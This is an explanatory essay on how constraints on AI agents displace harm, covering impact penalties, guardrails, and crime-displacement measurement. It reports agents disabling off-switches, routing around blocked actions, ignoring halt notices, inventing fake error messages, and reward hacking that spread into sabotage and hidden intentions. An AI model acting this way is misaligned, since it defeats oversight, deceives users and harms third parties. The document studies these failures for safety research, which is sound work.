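### Measuring the change

Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become for the agent to get to other states. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps it takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$ under policy $\pi$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

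$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. Number all the states $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and let $L_i$ be how much less reachable $z_i$ is from the current state than from the baseline, counting any gain as zero:

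$$L_i = \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; z_i) - R(s_t; z_i)\big).$$

The deviation is the average of these losses, $d_{RR} = (L_1 + \dots + L_m)/m$.

Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it costs more.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, looks at how well the agent could perform other tasks. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

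$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The program divides this by a scaling factor (such as the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$), multiplies the quotient by a weight $\lambda$, and subtracts the result from the task reward.

The extra reward functions don't have to describe anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one gridworld five were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that this works because damage tends to affect many possible tasks at once. The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its own off-switch, because the agent can do more afterwards.

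### The box and the longer path

In the box gridworld, from a 2017 set of safety tests, a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right, where it can still move the box. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. Suppose the paths take 5 and 7 moves, so they earn 45 and 43 points. Without a penalty on side effects, the agent takes the shorter path.

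A penalty based only on whether the agent can restore the baseline state doesn't change this. Even if the agent pushes the box to the right and back, it ends up on the other side of the box, so both paths receive the maximum penalty. Relative reachability distinguishes the paths because a box in the corner rules out many more future states. If the deviations over the whole trip total 0.6 for the short path and 0.4 for the long one, the agent takes the long path once $\beta$ is above 10. In the 2018 experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility led to the safe path with every baseline, while the simpler penalty never did.

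In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. With exact calculations, the agent always avoided the corner. Exact calculations are impractical in larger worlds, so they also tested a small neural network that estimated the reward. With the network, the agent caused the side effect in about 22% of episodes.

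### When the agent undoes its own work

Two tasks from Krakovna and colleagues' papers show how the choice of baseline can reintroduce harm. In a 2018 gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end and breaks. In a 2020 example, the agent has to leave a house and go to a store. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase inside.

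Suppose the trip to the store also earns 50 points, and the penalty is 2 points whenever the vase's position or condition differs from the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the agent loses 2 points at every step while the difference lasts, which is 18 steps if it keeps the rescued vase safe, 6 if it puts the vase back on the belt to break, and 10 if the wind breaks the vase in the house. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 2 points for each action that changes what will happen to the vase.

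| What the agent does | Vase | Score, inaction baseline | Score, stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and leaves it safe | Intact | 50 − 36 = 14 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | Broken | 50 − 12 = 38 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
| Leaves the door open | Broken | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Closes the door | Intact | 50 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent scores highest if it rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting. In the door example, the same incentive is useful because it makes the agent close the door and save the vase. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive in both cases. The agent leaves the rescued vase alone, but it also leaves the door open, because it has already been penalized for the vase breaking and would be penalized again for preventing it.

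Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that an agent should offset the effects of actions that were only a means to its goal, but should not undo the goal itself. It should reverse the effects of opening the door, which it did only to reach the store, and leave the vase intact, because saving it was the purpose of the rescue. Neither baseline makes this distinction.

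One proposed remedy is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent while its task remains complete. In the example, a reward of more than 2 points for every step on which the rescued vase is safe would stop the agent from putting it back. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward may be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Some tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that keeps receiving points after finishing has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

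### Harm that the penalty adds

Turner and colleagues compared versions of attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. The agent could push a box into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person.

| Penalty | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harm | Harm | Harm | Safe | Safe |
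| Starting-state baseline | Safe | Safe | Harm | Safe | Harm |
| Inaction baseline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Harm | Safe |
| Stepwise baseline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Stepwise baseline, charging only for losses | Safe | Safe | Harm | Safe | Safe |

The agent without a penalty left the vase and the pallet alone, so the harm in those two columns came from the penalties. If the five harms count equally, the starting-state baseline removed two and added one, a displacement ratio of 0.5. The inaction baseline removed three and added one, a ratio of about 0.33. Both penalties therefore reduced total harm across these tests, but the ratio depends on the situations the agent encounters. In a warehouse with many moving pallets and no boxes, the starting-state baseline could easily add more harm than it removes.

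The stepwise baseline passed every test, but none of the five resembled the open door, where its weakness would have shown.

### SafeLife

These gridworlds have only a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much more complex test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Green patterns don't affect its reward but are easy to disrupt, and the test measures how much of them the agent disturbs. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

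Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows the results for levels with spawners where the task was to remove patterns. Disruption scores are shares of the maximum possible, and episodes ended after about 1,000 steps.

| Penalty weight | Task performance | Average steps | Green disruption | Yellow disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
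| 0 | 76% | 131 | 28% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 23% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 998 | 10% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 1% | 11% |

The yellow score is about 10% even if the agent never touches a yellow cell, because the cells are random. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the agent disturbed slightly less green but destroyed most of the yellow. Every new yellow cell was a change from the starting state, so the agent could lower its penalty by removing it. The score averages over 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, so destroying patterns that soon grew back would hardly have affected it. The agent therefore probably destroyed many of the spawners, which Wainwright and Eckersley say such agents prefer to do.

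The two colours have different maximum scores, so dividing one change by the other doesn't give a displacement ratio. But green disruption fell by 5 percentage points and yellow rose by 82, so total disruption increased if a point of yellow matters more than about 6% as much as a point of green. At a weight of 1.5, the agent caused almost no harm but did almost none of its task.

The same penalty was more useful in levels without spawners. At a weight of 1.0, green disruption fell from 27% to 19% when the task was to remove patterns, and from 35% to 21% when it was to create them. Performance fell by 6 percentage points in each case. The worst result came from levels where the agent only had to find the exit. There, a weight of 0.1 cut the agent's success rate from 64% to 6.7%, while green disruption rose slightly, from 62% to 65%.

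In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. They used a single extra reward function, a neural network trained to compress images of the game into one number. The table shows how much the agent disrupted green patterns relative to an agent without a penalty.

| Task | Green disruption, relative to no penalty |
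|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% |

In the levels with spawners, the agent also earned 11% more reward and finished in a third less time. An agent with the simple penalty on changed cells usually earned nothing there, though it disturbed less green than the agent using attainable utility preservation in two of the tasks without spawners. Turner and colleagues suspect that their penalty also helped the agent learn its task, which would explain the higher reward. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely.

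These results are considerably better than those of the simple penalty, but the main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on a wider variety of levels, but stayed below those of an agent without a penalty. The study also scored only green cells, so it can't show whether the agent did more damage to yellow ones.

### Harm outside the measure

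*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. If a delivery robot parks across a staircase it never uses, people on the stairs are stuck, but the robot can still perform all its possible tasks, so it receives no penalty. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that an agent's more distant effects might not affect its ability to perform other tasks.

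A penalty can also measure the wrong property of a change. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one process releases 10 tonnes of oxygen and another releases 4 tonnes of poison for the same output. The AI would choose the second process because its waste has less mass. Increasing the penalty would only strengthen this preference, until the penalty was so large that the AI shut down the plant. The designer could penalize toxicity instead, but would then have to know which waste products are harmful, and the penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The penalty on mass would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

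Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. If an agent driving a car stops steering on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that an agent judged against this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default policy for such tasks, but this takes a lot of work and isn't always possible.

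Some environments are so sensitive that almost any action changes them. If an agent's movements slightly alter next month's weather, a penalty that treats all changes alike will keep it from moving. Lowering the penalty's weight frees the agent to act but also reduces the penalty for serious damage. Designers often start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may move the agent directly from doing nothing to causing harm, because the range of good weights can be narrow or may not exist.

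Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight during use. Their method penalises actions that several overseeing programs score differently from a cautious default, and updates the weight by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss observed at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the rate of loss the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. Each harmful action raises the weight and each safe one lowers it, so the long-run rate of loss settles at or below $\alpha$. The method still requires a safe default, and harm that nobody includes in $\ell_t$ doesn't raise the weight.

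*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes another method, which keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative changes. This avoids discouraging improvements, but a similar choice led the agent to disable its off-switch in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents built on language models can send emails, edit records and delete files, so they have many ways to cause side effects while completing an ordinary request. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this harmful success and warns that users may overlook the damage because the task appears to have gone well.

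Several recent studies compare the agent's changes with what the user authorised, instead of measuring deviation from inaction. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. Among runs that met the user's goal and began with a clear request, the share was 4.1%.

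Requiring three of the models to confirm their actions cut these violations by 52 to 71%, but lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. This resembles the trade-off in SafeLife, except that the measure here counts unauthorised changes, which may be harmless, and leaves out authorised changes that do damage.

Training can leave out the same harm. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined the automatic checks in two sets of tasks that researchers use to test agents and to reward them during training. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request payment from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. When Abrich added a duplicate request, the checks still passed, and three published training methods would have given the run full reward. In WorkArena, the checks passed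 all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field on a form, at least when the checks ran only once, after the agent submitted the form.

Abrich wrote these errors by hand, so the audit doesn't show how often agents make them. But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a study by Li in which leading agents often repeated an action when they couldn't tell whether it had worked. They did so in 56 to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the system had delivered the request twice.

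Abrich fixed the payment check by adding a rule that counts the new requests, and made a similar repair to the check for a task about adding songs to a music queue. The repaired checks rejected every planted duplicate and accepted every correct solution. They also accepted an earlier run in which an agent had added the right songs and then started playing music without being asked.

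## Language-model agents after a refused action

Checks that run after a task, such as the ones Abrich repaired, can find damage but can't prevent it, so developers often place a guardrail between a language model and its tools. The model writes a request for an action, such as a bank transfer, and the guardrail allows or rejects it. In many systems the model receives a rejection as text, much like an error message. It may then try another action, ask the user for help or report that it can't finish.

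A refusal therefore doesn't settle how the task ends. The model still has the user's instructions, so it may move on to the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose a guardrail catches a share $c$ of harmful requests, and after each rejection the agent makes another harmful request with probability $r$. Otherwise it stops or does something harmless. If the agent's first request is harmful, the probability $P$ that a harmful action eventually gets through is

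$$P = (1-c) + c\,r\,P, \quad \text{so} \quad P = \frac{1-c}{1-cr}.$$

With $c = 0.9$, $P$ is 10% if the agent always gives up after a refusal, 18% if it tries again half the time, and 53% if it tries again nine times out of ten. A guardrail that catches 90% of harmful requests can therefore fail in more than half of these tasks. The formula assumes the guardrail is equally likely to catch every attempt. If the rejections help the agent find a request that will pass, $P$ is higher.

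### What agents did after a block

The agent's next request may also be better than the one the guardrail rejected. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tracked what agents did after a block until the task ended. They studied attacks that plant instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page. For example, a user asks an agent to pay Alice, but the planted text tells it to pay Mallory.

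The researchers tested AttriGuard, a guardrail that checks whether the agent would still propose an action if outside text had less influence on it. They ran 14 tasks under three conditions, with the guardrail on and off, and repeated each combination five times, for 420 runs. In each task they tracked one unauthorised outcome and the outcome the user authorised. The table shows results for the condition in which outside text conflicted with the user's request.

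| Outcome | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 17 of 70 runs | 2 of 70 runs |
| Authorised | 38 of 70 runs | 47 of 70 runs |

The fall in unauthorised outcomes is statistically clear, but the rise in authorised ones could be due to chance. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that the guardrail would reduce users' authorised outcomes more when the outside text conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

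AttriGuard blocked 13 of the tracked unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and each time the user did not get the authorised outcome. The difference probably comes from the options that remained. If the user asked for a payment to Alice, an agent blocked from paying Mallory can still take the obvious next step and pay Alice, but an agent blocked from paying Alice has no correct payment left to make.

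Whether a block helps therefore depends heavily on which actions the guardrail blocks, and guardrails often block the wrong ones. In a separate test on constructed cases, AttriGuard blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Another guardrail, AgentWatcher, reduced successful attacks from 16% to zero on a set of 200 inputs, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 60% to 28%, a loss of two tasks for every attack stopped. When AgentWatcher flags an action in this set-up, the software cancels the action and deletes earlier tool results, which may explain some of the loss.

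Blocking an action can also weaken the checks on later ones. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, some interventions caused the guardrail to skip its usual check on the actions that followed. Of 168 privileged actions (such as payments) in runs with the guardrail on, 18 went unchecked for this reason. Fifteen did what the user had authorised, two produced the unauthorised outcome, and one did neither. The finding is exploratory, and later versions may not have the fault.

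This study comes close to measuring a constraint's effect on the total footprint, because it ran the same tasks with and without the guardrail. But it tracked only two outcomes per task, so an agent that paid Alice correctly and also emailed her account number to a stranger would have counted as a success.

### Attempts and completed violations

A guardrail's log shows how often an agent tried to break a rule, not how much harm it did or would have done. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) measures attempted and completed violations separately in a simulated bank. The bank's rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. In one setting the software blocked forbidden transfers, and in the other it recorded them but let them through.

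The researchers tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. When Llama could only write text, it never recommended breaking the rules. Once it had a transfer tool, it broke or tried to break them in 63% of ordinary requests. In tasks that required arithmetic first, it attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs in the blocking setting and completed one in 41% of runs in the permissive setting.

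Yu and colleagues conclude that counting only completed violations understates how often an agent tries to break a rule. The lower figure comes from runs in which the software blocked nothing, so the gap of 41 percentage points doesn't measure the harm that blocking prevented. The experiment also can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, because the agents received the same feedback in both settings.

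In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked to move $2,000. It proposed a single transfer in the blocking setting and two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive one. Because the feedback was identical and the model's output had no randomness, its first request should have been the same in both. Differences between the two settings therefore deserve little weight.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

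Agents have also worked around restrictions outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what the company's Claude models did on real websites and servers during tests and everyday internal work. The report groups the cases into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
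- reaching data that required a token or a fee
- getting around the limits of Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

In many of these cases, Claude met a restriction and continued past it. Some involved US federal, state and local government websites.

The best-known case probably wasn't displacement. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it left the form's name and contact fields empty. Neither account mentions a refusal that pushed the model towards the form, and the task itself allowed a harmful action.

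Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Philadelphia police stressed that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", a harm that a count of damaged systems or stolen records would not include.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This prevents harm through any live website, whereas blocking one website would have left the agent free to use another. However, more of the testing has to take place in simulations, which may not show how a model behaves on real systems.

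Anthropic had raised that concern itself in September, in an assessment of four of the more serious incidents. In those, a configuration error had left models connected to the internet during security exercises, and the models then broke into real systems. Anthropic identified recklessness as one of the causes, meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task because it had no working stop option, and it then broke into other organisations' systems.

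The assessment also suggests that information about permission can change what an agent does. When researchers reran parts of another incident and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 was much less responsive to added evidence that it was attacking real systems, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then built new security exercises, including one whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The task in these exercises was to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

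### Invented explanations

An agent that can't complete a task or get around a restriction can still produce an answer, which may be false. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) begins with an incident at a bank that was testing a customer-service agent built on GPT-4o. A user threatened to shut the agent down unless it revealed payment information. The agent replied with fake error messages, as if the software had crashed, and resumed normal service when the user changed approach.

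The researchers then deliberately created similar conflicts. Their agent had to help a customer with a bill, but a separate program rejected every attempt to open the billing records. A second language model played the customer, who grew increasingly frustrated. The researchers added instructions in stages, and each later stage removed another honest way out, such as admitting to being an AI or referring to bank policy.

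| Honest ways out | Turns | Turns with an invented explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All available | 360 | 0 |
| No data to share, no stepping out of role | 240 | 14 (6%) |
| Also no appeal to policy, no retractions | 240 | 71 (30%) |

The last two rows come from eight long sessions, in which the program rejected the agent's requests 255 times. Six of the sessions contained at least one invented explanation. In one reply, the agent blamed a delayed hand-off between the customer records system and a billing module. Its instructions described a customer records screen that was still loading, but no billing module or hand-off.

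While all the honest ways out were available, the agent leaked information from its instructions or the conversation 62 times in 360 turns, or about 17 times per 100. Removing the data ended the leaks but led to about 6 invented explanations per 100 turns in the middle row and 30 in the last. If one invented explanation is as bad as one leak, the displacement ratio (invented explanations per leak prevented) is about 0.3 in the middle row and 1.7 in the last. The comparison is crude because the stages differed in several ways. The customer was a program, so the study can't show what harm either the leaks or the invented explanations would have done to a person.

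Rodríguez and colleagues call the behaviour spontaneous, which is too strong. The early stages of their study gave the agent permission to offer plausible explanations and hinted at such excuses. The strictest stage showed it fragments of error messages, which it completed. But the hints alone weren't enough, since the agent invented nothing while it still had honest options. The study tested only GPT-4o, now an old model, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

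The researchers also ran the experiment with agents for other parts of a bank. In the middle condition, four of the five agents invented explanations. The fifth, a compliance officer, replied that it wasn't authorised to comment, which its formal role allowed. That reply was true and ended the exchange without breaking a rule, so it served as a stop option.

The agent used the real billing figures when the researchers supplied them before it had invented any explanations, but ignored them when they were supplied after three or more invented replies. The researchers ran each of these six tests only once, so the pattern needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

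### Whether agents stop when told to

A stop option is useful only if the agent takes it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether agents comply with a standard notice that a server can show to automated visitors. One version asks them to leave when they log in, and another asks them to stop mid-task. Agents can ignore the notice and carry on.

Most of the models often complied when they received the notice at login. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o withdrew in 55 to 75% of cases. An open-weight Llama model mostly did not respond to it. In an earlier round of the experiment, every agent completed the task without the notice, so the notice caused the withdrawals. GPT-4o usually went ahead when told in its instructions that the server's owner had approved the work, which may well be the right response.

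Stopping partway through a task was harder. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini began a routine check of a server's health and received a halt notice after one or two commands. They stopped in none of the 40 runs, and ran about 2.5 more commands on average, nearly the rest of the job. In half of the runs, the notice appeared in a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it appeared as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but continued. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same test, so not all models fail this way.

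The remaining commands only read information, so continuing did no damage. The result still matters for guardrails, because a refusal often reaches the model through the same channel as a command's output. Unlike a halt notice, though, a refusal blocks the action even if the model ignores the text.

Munirathinam also tested a program that shut down the agent's loop as soon as the halt notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas 23% of runs stopped when the agents only received the request. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar approach for attempts to escape a testing environment. A classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

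Ending the task reduces $r$, the chance of another harmful attempt, to zero whenever the classifier catches the first one, but it also prevents the agent from recovering. If AttriGuard had ended every task at the first block, the users in Ahad and colleagues' study would have lost the 12 runs in which the agent went on to do the right thing. That loss is acceptable when another attempt could do serious damage, but probably not when the worst outcome is a calendar entry on the wrong day.

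### Forbidding cheating during training

A rule can also change what a model learns. In reward hacking, a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers score the task. Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) by training a model on real coding environments it had used to develop Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

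The misbehaviour spread further when the training prompt forbade cheating than when it allowed cheating, even though the model could earn reward by cheating in both cases. A likely explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking an explicit rule learns to break rules more generally, while a model that cheats with permission hasn't broken one. The models that Liu and colleagues trained under a long series of patches also became better at getting round rules they had never seen.

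This is an unusual kind of displacement because the additional harm appears in tasks unrelated to the rule. The comparison applies only to rules that the reward contradicts, so it doesn't imply that trainers should avoid forbidding things. A model that isn't rewarded for cheating doesn't learn the same lesson. Permitting cheating in the prompt also doesn't stop the model from cheating. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour.

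## Measuring displacement

Ahad and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without a guardrail, so they could see how it changed the outcomes. Criminologists can't rerun a year in a city, so they have had to estimate displacement from ordinary crime records. Much of their method also works for software.

Counting incidents only inside the constrained area can't show whether harm has moved elsewhere or changed form. Suppose a city puts gates across the alleys of one neighbourhood, and burglaries there fall from 100 a year to 70. The neighbourhood's burglary count would be 70 whether the burglars gave up, moved two streets away or started robbing people. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* therefore recommends measuring three areas before and after the change. The target is where the rule applies. The buffer is where harm could plausibly move. The control resembles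 the target, but neither the rule nor the displaced harm should affect it.

A buffer can be a method, target or activity as well as a place. After a city gates its alleys, burglars might enter houses from the front, break into shops or turn to robbery, and an evaluator would need to count each separately. To choose a buffer, the evaluator therefore has to predict which substitutes people will use.

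### The weighted displacement quotient

The criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined these counts into one number in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the number of crimes in the target, buffer and control, with 0 for the period before the change and 1 for the period after. The weighted displacement quotient is

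$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}.$$

Suppose crimes in the target fall from 100 to 70, crimes in the buffer rise from 50 to 65, and the control stays at 200. The top of the fraction is 65/200 − 50/200 = 0.075, and the bottom is 70/200 − 100/200 = −0.15. The quotient is −0.5, so half of the reduction reappeared in the buffer. This is a displacement ratio of 0.5 with the sign reversed. If the target improved, a quotient below −1 means total crime rose relative to the control, and one above 0 means the buffer improved too.

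A different trend in the control can completely change the conclusion. If crime in the control had fallen from 200 to 160, we would expect a 20% fall everywhere, to 80 in the target and 40 in the buffer. The rule would have prevented only 10 crimes in the target, while the buffer had 25 more than expected. The quotient would be −2.5, even though the counts in the target and buffer are the same as before.

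A badly chosen control can also hide displacement. Suppose the 30 crimes that disappeared from the target all moved into the control, which rose from 200 to 230, while the buffer stayed at 50. The quotient would be about +0.17, so an evaluator would report a benefit to the surrounding area even though the total number of crimes hadn't changed.

### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examines measures that make crime harder or less rewarding in particular situations, and finds displacement about as often as spillover of benefits. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009) breaks the results down by which aspect of the crime could have changed.

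| What could change | Checks | Displacement | Spillover of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and spillover were about equally common overall only because almost half the checks looked for movement to other places. In the other 300, displacement appeared 28% of the time and spillover 17%. A study that looks only at nearby streets may therefore give too favourable a picture.

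These percentages are rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or spillover, and that many of the studies had weak designs. Most studies gave no way to compare the harm that moved with the harm prevented. Thirteen allowed this comparison for nearby places, and when crime moved, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area.

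A later review of policing, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), examined 78 tests of extra policing in small, high-crime areas. In most tests, crime fell in the target area, and surrounding areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Another later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covers 43 studies of larger areas and concludes that displacement wasn't common there either.

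Some studies do find displacement. *Place Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) examines more intensive policing and city services on selected streets in Bogotá. The direct effects were modest, and property crime moved nearby. *When crime moves* re-examines a police operation in Newark, New Jersey, after which crime shifted to other places and times.

Research on crime displacement is reassuring overall, but it may be too optimistic for software. Guerette gives two reasons why crime often doesn't move. Many offenders don't think another opportunity is worth the effort, so a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has better security. Offenders are also unsure how far a police operation extends, so they avoid nearby streets as well. These reasons apply less well to a delivery robot that must reach a desk and has exact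 information about which hallway is closed.

### What an evaluation can miss

If the buffer is too small, the evaluator won't see harm that moved beyond it. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, measured crime around redeveloped housing in Milwaukee in two rings, one from the edge of the site to 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) and another from there to 2,000 feet. Comparing the 15 months before the main construction period with the 15 months after it gave a weighted displacement quotient for violent and sexual crime of −0.4 in the inner ring and −1.4 in the outer one. An evaluator who checked only the inner ring would have concluded that most of the benefit remained, but across both rings, 1.8 crimes appeared nearby for each one prevented.

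But when Cahill used 18-month periods, both quotients were close to zero. The redevelopment had barely changed violent crime in the target area, and dividing by such a small reduction makes the quotient unstable. The Milwaukee figures are therefore poor evidence that total crime rose, though they show how a narrow buffer could hide a rise.

Harm can also change into a type that nobody counts. At one of the redeveloped sites in Washington, D.C., housing staff believed that drug dealers had moved a few blocks away. Cahill's quotients showed a spillover of benefits around the site, but they couldn't have detected such a move because the police data covered only the FBI's main list of serious offences, which leaves out drug dealing. Guerette adds that offenders may switch to crimes that victims rarely report, such as shoplifting, or move to a jurisdiction that doesn't share its data.

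Even with the right buffer, there may be too few crimes to tell displacement from chance. *Measuring immediate spatial displacement* argues that conventional evaluations are poor at detecting displacement, partly because researchers design them to detect the main effect. If crimes occur independently, the standard error of a change between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. In the first worked example, the standard error for the fall of 30 in the target is $\sqrt{100 + 70}$, or about 13, so the fall is probably real. For the rise of 15 in the buffer, it is $\sqrt{50 + 65}$, or about 11, so the rise could easily be chance. The 95% range for the change in the buffer runs from 6 fewer crimes to 36 more.

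An evaluator could accurately report "no significant displacement" from these counts, even though they are compatible with more crimes moving than the rule prevented. Widening the buffer doesn't solve this, because if the same 15 crimes moved into an area that already had 1,000, the standard error would be about 45. Using several rings, as Cahill did, at least shows whether the result depends on the buffer's size.

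### Running the same task twice

For a software agent, the target is the set of actions the constraint covers, and the buffer is everything else the agent can do with its tools. The control can be much better than a similar neighbourhood, because a tester can run the same task with and without the constraint, restoring the same files, accounts and messages before each run.

The tester can then calculate the displacement ratio from the differences in harm between the two runs, summed over all tasks. The tester should look at what each run actually did, because a log of blocked attempts doesn't measure harm. This requires a log of what the agent read and sent as well as the final state of the files, because reading private data changes nothing and a sent email can't be recalled.

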